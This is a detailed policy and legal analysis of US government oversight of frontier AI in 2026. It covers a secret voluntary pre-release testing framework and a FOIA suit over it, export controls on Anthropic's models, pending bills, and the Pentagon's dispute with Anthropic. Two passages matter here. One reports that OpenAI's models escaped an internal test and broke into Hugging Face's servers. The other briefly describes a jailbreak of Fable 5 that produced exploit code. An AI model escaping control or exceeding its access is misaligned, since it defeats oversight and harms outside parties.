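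Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August, officials went through the finished text with a larger group. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, and Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) added Google. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it.

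Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the report is accurate, this definition is narrower than the order's because it leaves out open models, which anyone can download. It is also broader, because "national security risks" could include biological or nuclear dangers, while the order is concerned only with cyber capabilities. Officials may be able to use the classified benchmark to settle which models are covered, but outsiders can't tell which test applies.

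Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the 30-day review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to the model in this period. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) takes this to mean the company's own employees. If that is right, the company would be giving up a lot for a voluntary scheme, because leading developers use their newest models for their own programming and research.

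Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testing a near-final version avoids the problem of the 2024 o1 test, in which the model lacked some of its planned protections, but it also leaves the developer less time to fix anything the testers find. Companies with less advanced systems will probably not take part.

The reported text of the framework does not restrict open models after their release. This is a large gap if the aim is to learn about dangerous capabilities early, since a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. Even then, Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open models, would be unlikely to join. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said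 in the 7 August issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. In the same issue, a person familiar with the discussions said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

The government was previewing models before the framework existed. Forlini reported that officials worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. De Mooy described those eight weeks as a period of informal pressure, in which the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The framework may therefore have put an existing practice in writing.

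### The suit for the documents

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, has tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. On 7 August it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy in the White House; the White House science office; the Treasury; and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme. It made the same three requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had set up under another part of the order.

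ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because it was short of resources. None of the four had produced a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of the month. The *Complaint* (2026) asked for what the group called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It argued that this information would soon be out of date, since a new frontier model goes through the process every few weeks or months.

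The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. According to Bot Mutiny, the accompanying index lists the following:

| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
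| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information only if it is properly classified. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", but a White House official, asked about publication, told Axios on 3 August that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The two positions are hard to reconcile, though not strictly contradictory, because officials can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it. A judge would probably want to know when and why officials classified the framework.

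Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with federal agencies. The Act could cover parts of the correspondence with laboratories, but it less obviously covers rules that the government wrote itself.

Exemption 5 covers internal government communications, including legal advice and the discussion that precedes a decision. The draft order from May looks like a typical example, but the framework does not, because it is a finished policy that officials have already shown to several competing companies, and courts are generally reluctant to let agencies hide rules they are applying. The government also invokes the privilege for communications with the president, which may be a stronger argument.

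The strongest claim is probably Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. The government said it drew the trusted partners' names from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence, and companies do not normally have to reveal their customers to competitors.

Despite the refusal, the index suggests that developers propose partners from among their customers and that the government then clears them. The first message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was ready and a day before CNBC reported that OpenAI had limited its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. The government pointed to only one record on the legal authority for the scheme, the draft order from May. That draft contains a discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. If officials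 wrote a fuller legal justification, it does not appear in the index. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Whether the rules need to be secret

Officials have said little in defence of the secrecy. The White House gave Semafor no reason for it in August, and the letter of 30 October mostly cites legal grounds rather than explaining why secrecy is needed. But there is a reasonable case for it. A developer that knew the benchmark questions could train a model on them, or train it to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous, and which it has not thought to test. A list of trusted partners would show attackers where they could try to steal a powerful hacking tool. This worry is realistic, because an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's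 access.

The other attraction is flexibility. Federal rules usually take months or years to write, and models change much faster. A seven-page understanding with a handful of companies is easy to revise when a new kind of risk appears, and NIST gave the same reason for drafting its own agreements loosely. A defender could add that because joining is voluntary, the scheme doesn't need to be as public as a binding regulation.

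These arguments are convincing for the benchmark and fairly convincing for the partner list, but much weaker for the procedure. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, and points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret methods of assessment. An exporter of encryption software could look up the key length that triggered a review without learning how the government would attack the code. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, with classified tests behind it. She acknowledges that computing power alone would be a poor screen, because developers can improve a finished model without using enough extra computing power to cross the threshold. Still, with even a rough public screen, a company would know whether to expect a review. Publishing the length of a review, the possible outcomes and the way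 to appeal would help an attacker very little.

The most immediate complaint comes from developers who have not been briefed. Semafor reported worries in the industry that these firms would not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be volunteering for, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had early access as partners at the start of August. The government has not published the criteria for access, and a small company or university has no obvious way to apply.

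Some critics doubt that "voluntary" is the right word. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) uses a similar label. The text of the order doesn't support that label, but the June action against Anthropic does to some extent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected instead to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

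Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms and legal basis it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, praised the administration's efforts on AI and objected only to the framework's confidentiality.

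The secrecy also makes it harder for independent safety researchers to plan their work. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's silence. Researchers who want to prevent a repeat don't know whether the federal review looks for such behaviour, so they may duplicate its tests or skip tests that they wrongly assume it includes. According to De Mooy, days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, which had helped researchers.

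Allied governments are in a similar position, although many of their companies and public services depend on American models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The White House had asked companies in September to hold new models back from British testers, which suggested that the framework could be used that way. Without the text, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the request followed from the framework or was made separately.

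## What the US government can compel

Congress has passed no law that clearly lets the government demand access to an unreleased AI model or block its release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to take two models off the market. Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries, and it doesn't give officials the right to test models. Even so, by the end of the month the controls had been lifted and Anthropic had publicly promised to give the government more early access than before.

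### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Before the release, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

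Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

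Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The company later tested this, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These results suggest that the reported bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, but they can't rule out that someone more skilled could have taken the technique further. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

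Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a stated export, without publishing a rule. Anthropic needed a licence before any transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched off both models for everyone late that day.

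Commerce had used such letters before, but for narrower purposes. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that it had sent them to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the letters usually name particular buyers and often precede public rules, and it found no precedent for one this broad.

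Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first for selected users, while Fable 5, the public version, stayed off. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

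His withdrawal letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms are not public, as Spencer Fane pointed out.

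Anthropic published a longer list of promises the same day. Before broadly releasing models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give designated agencies "expanded early access" to the models and their safeguards. It would also assign staff to help the evaluators, supply computing power for government research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It had already trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

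Anthropic had already been giving the government early access for nearly two years before the controls, but the controls made it riskier to stop. The commitment on protocols for future releases is broad enough that Commerce could treat a refusal of early access as a breach and reimpose the controls. In September, Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic again because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

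### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. The company said it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government, was limiting the launch at the government's request, and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes both statements and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. OpenAI launched the models publicly the next day.

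OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases", in a statement that Mayer Brown quotes. Public accounts describe a request and mention no is-informed letter to OpenAI. The request kept the models from most Americans, but an export control can't stop an American company from serving American citizens at home. Anthropic's American customers lost access only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. OpenAI therefore accepted a limit on Americans' access that Commerce could not have ordered under the powers it had used two weeks earlier.

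### The two legal grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those regulations.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, the president leads a process in which several departments identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a period for public notice and comment. The commerce secretary then controls exports of the technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

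Congress thus approved of letters to single companies, which supports the government's position. But it granted that power for technologies that have been through the identification process. Published accounts of the June letter don't mention that AI models had been through this process, which includes a notice-and-comment period that would have left a public record. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, so no earlier case shows whether it can skip the identification process in an emergency.

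Section 4817 also bars Commerce from controlling anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" such as publications. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats that protection as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack. That is true of the regulations as a whole, but not of controls under section 4817. A challenger could therefore use the protection against this part of Lutnick's case if a court accepted that a model or its answers are informational materials.

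BIS's regulation, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, is a better fit in some ways. It lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. Those countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries under heavier restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The power covers any item subject to the export regulations, whether or not it is on the control list. This helped Lutnick because model weights were not on the list, the Trump administration having rescinded in May 2025 a Biden-era rule that would have added them.

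The difficulty is the breadth of the order. The regulation covers the military-intelligence services of a few countries, and it defines the forbidden use as work on military equipment, such as developing or operating it, in support of those services. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a licence requirement that applied regardless of country or use.

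The best argument for a worldwide control is that a control limited to China would achieve little if Anthropic can't tell who its users are. A Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Spain and open an account. This argument doesn't apply to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, because the company knows who they are. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 controls two weeks later.

### Whether remote use is an export

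Both grounds apply only if there is an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also treats giving "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. According to BIS's *Part 734*, a "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing.

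If Anthropic sent a copy of its weights to a data centre in France, that would look like an ordinary export. If a Canadian engineer worked directly with the weights in San Francisco, that would probably be a deemed export to Canada. But most foreign users of Fable 5 only sent questions and received answers. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and these users never saw them or the source code.

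BIS's past statements favour the customer. It said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not, by itself, a release.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein took the bill as a sign that the House did not think existing law covered such use. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, so the advisory opinions are better evidence.

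The government could reply that distillation lets a user copy a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison works well for an ordinary customer but is less convincing for a rival laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy the model. Even so, a control aimed at that behaviour would not need to cut off everyone else.

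The government could also treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggested that some answers might qualify, such as ones that help someone build a controlled hacking tool. This approach avoids the argument about release, because the answer clearly goes to the user. It would cover a working exploit but not a summary of a contract, so the government would have to identify which controlled items the answers helped to make. Lutnick's letter named the models but no controlled items.

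The output theory also suggests a narrower remedy. If only certain answers are controlled, a developer could comply by blocking them. To justify cutting off all foreign access, the government would then need to show that the filters were too weak, which Anthropic disputed. Rozenshtein nonetheless called the government's authority plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it "novel and uncertain". The government has a fairly strong case for controlling transfers of weights, and it may be able to control some answers too, but its case for controlling all remote use by foreigners is weak.

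No court had to decide the question in June, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. But one of its customers sued, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to set the order aside, arguing that it exceeded the export statute. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

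### What a letter would mean for foreign testers

If Commerce sent a developer a letter like the one of 12 June, the developer would need a licence before giving an unreleased model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The statutory definition of "foreign person", reprinted by CustomsMobile, includes foreign governments and their agencies, so the requirement would apply to the institute as it would to any foreign customer.

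Allied agencies can normally use the licence exception for cooperating governments in the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. But section 744.22 keeps only one paragraph of that exception, and BIS rules elsewhere describe that paragraph as covering items for the official use of a US agency. A letter under section 744.22 would therefore stop allies from using the exception. Under the same section, officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for Russian military intelligence but badly suits a British testing body. Commerce could still exempt the institute by name, as it exempted Anthropic's partners on 26 June.

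The strength of such a ban would depend on what the testers receive. Sending the weights to London would be an export on almost any reading. If British staff only sent queries to the developer's servers, the doubts about remote use would apply to them too. The developer could challenge the letter, but it would be risking criminal penalties mainly for the benefit of a foreign government.

Joint testing would also become harder. A British official working beside CAISI staff in Washington would be a foreign person, so sharing controlled technology with that official would be a deemed export to Britain. An American colleague could run the same test without a licence. If the output theory is right, even a test report containing working exploit code might need a licence.

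Section 744.22 does not distinguish between released and unreleased models. A letter from Commerce restricting a model before launch would also be politically easier, since no customers would lose a product they already used. Commerce does not publish these letters, so an ally might learn about the restriction only when the developer stopped cooperating.

There is no public evidence that officials have used a letter this way. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that Europeans should not read the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allied countries. The facts support this, because the dispute was about a jailbreak and the order treated all foreigners alike. In September, the White House did single out an ally when it asked for new models to be kept from British testers, but reports describe this as a request rather than a licence requirement.

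### Objections and the government's answers

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, admitted at a House hearing in July that the Anthropic controls had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). He said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Kessler's answer is more consistent with the regulation than with section 4817, under which several departments are supposed to identify the technology first.

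Kessler also denied that the decision had rested on a phone call from Amazon. He said officials had made their own assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread, and when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have been more worried on 12 June, before it had finished testing, but outsiders can't tell because no assessment has been published.

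The free-speech objection starts from a 1990s dispute over export licences. An academic named Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program, arguing that they were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A district court agreed that software could be speech. The appeals court treated object code differently because it instructs machines rather than people. The case did not set a binding precedent (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

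Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but probably not the weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for dangerous models if it includes procedural safeguards. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights and recommends building in speech protections either way. The government would presumably answer that Lutnick restricted a hacking capability, not the expression of ideas. That answer is reasonable on the merits, but the June letter had few of the safeguards Mark and Scher have in mind.

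They also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law first. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, so a court might well treat its removal as such a decision.

The due process complaint is that Anthropic had little chance to respond. It said it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the deadline was about 90 minutes away. Officials can cite the urgency of the threat, the hours of talks they say came first, and the letter's instructions for applying for a licence. But an application that starts from a presumption of denial is a poor substitute for a hearing. The later letter withdrawing the controls also did not promise notice or an appeal if the government reimposed them.

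Some observers suspected retaliation. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting. A federal judge struck down that blacklisting in August for violating the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling did not concern export controls, but it suggests that claiming national security would not by itself defeat a constitutional challenge to a future letter.

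### Whether the voluntary scheme is licensing in practice

Critics on both the left and the right say the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. The left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress argues that the president now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, agrees and adds that even the administration doesn't seem to know what a developer would have to do to win approval.

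The clearest evidence that companies could face export controls as a penalty for staying out of the voluntary scheme comes from Kessler, an official responsible for those controls. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

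OpenAI delayed its public launch until the government was satisfied. According to government officials, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and then received an order that took it off the market.

But the label is too strong in some respects. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a licence, and no published rule requires a developer to wait for one. A company that served only users it had verified as American would not need Commerce's permission under export law. The evidence also covers only two developers over about a month, before the August framework existed. Other companies may have cooperated because they wanted to or hoped for government contracts.

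A licence also protects the company that holds it, but a developer under this system faces some of the burdens of licensing and cannot rely on the permission it gets. If Reuters' source is right that the government approved Fable 5 before launch, the approval lasted three days. For OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, government approval was in practice a condition of keeping a leading model on the market. It isn't yet clear whether this is true for every developer. A good test would be how officials treat the next developer that refuses a government request.

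*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives a less sinister explanation for what happened. It argues that officials turn to emergency export controls and private pressure because the United States has no standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. It proposes giving the government better powers.

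### The bills in Congress

Anthropic has also asked for a law. Days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also called for protections against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

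By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Access to models | Power over release | Status, December 2026 |
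| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations under the new regulator | Government may block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Evaluations under the new regulator | Advanced models need approval before release | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Government may block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

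The MONITOR Act would create ordinary licensing. A developer could not launch an advanced model until the regulator had decided, so a slow decision would delay the launch. With only a power to block, the regulator has to act in time to stop a release. The FRONTIER Act's power to block would still be much stronger than Executive Order 14409, which provides no such power. But without binding safety standards, developers might struggle to predict what would lead to a block.

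The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access. Evaluators inside a company could presumably watch a model develop during training, instead of receiving a nearly finished version for up to 30 days. They could learn about a dangerous ability while the developer still had time to change course. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give companies a financial reason to look for problems themselves.

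Any of these laws would give the government a firmer legal basis than a strained reading of "export", and would cover releases to Americans as well as foreigners. But Mark and Scher warn that federal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in less than five months.

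## Legal authorities for testing in defence and security settings

A government has the strongest right to test a model when it is the customer, because it can write testing into the contract. If a model runs on the government's own secure systems, officials can examine that copy closely but have no right to the next version. They have the least authority over a model that a company keeps for itself. In the United States, the closest thing to a power to test such a model is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that President Biden used in 2023 to demand test results.

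### Models the government buys

The Defense Department can buy frontier AI through prototype agreements, which avoid most of the ordinary procurement rules. Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code allows these agreements for projects that make the department's personnel or equipment more effective. Congress defined a prototype broadly enough to include a new military use of a commercial product, so a chatbot already on sale can qualify. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can award a production contract without another competition.

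In July 2025 Anthropic received a two-year agreement of this kind, worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. Section 4022 has no standard clause on testing AI models, so the parties must negotiate which version the department receives, when it arrives and who sees the results. A promise to deliver each model 30 days before public release would be enforceable like any other term, but no such promise is publicly known. The department's January 2026 AI strategy set the less ambitious goal of having new models in use within 30 days after their public release.

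The department and outside cloud providers check the security of each new Claude model and evaluate it before approving it for operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The tests come before military use, which may be well after the model's public release.

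Stricter rules apply to major acquisition programmes, such as a new aircraft or missile system. Under section 4171 of title 10, such a programme cannot move beyond its first small production run until it has completed operational testing. Section 139 defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, and a computer simulation is not enough on its own. The contractor's staff may take part only in roles they would have in combat.

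These rules are strong because a programme cannot go ahead without the test, but they apply to the whole programme, not to the AI model inside it. If the Army built Claude into a new missile-defence system, testers would examine how well soldiers could fight with that system. They would probably never test a chatbot that analysts used through a subscription. The office that oversees this testing also now has less capacity because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

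Congress has started to write rules for AI models. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025, required the defence department to form a team to assess the AI models it uses and to produce a common framework for those assessments by June 2027. It also called for security standards that the department can impose on AI suppliers through their contracts. The act for fiscal year 2024 had already required a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, for the foundation models that the department was adopting. All these provisions concern models that the department uses or plans to use, so they do not bind a company that sells it nothing.

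### Purchasing power in the Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the department was about how the military could use Claude, not about access for testing. It is still the best evidence of how much pressure a government customer can put on a developer.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without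 the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, but the company told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure therefore came from the department's influence over other companies.

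Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts, because Congress requires all cases under the newer statute to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Feature | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
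| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model and switch it off, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The court noted that the department tests every new version, and that officials had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The day after the designation,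 a senior official emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using an old version forever. The majority also held that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude before excluding it. In the majority's view, he acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

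Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts and that the majority had stretched it to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic, shares her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to force contractors to accept the government's terms.

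The two courts' rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the motive. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. On motive, Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit because it was about a contract term. But Anthropic's refusal of that term doesn't explain why he tried to stop every military contractor from doing unrelated business with the company. That attempt supports Judge Lin, as does his announcement, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology.

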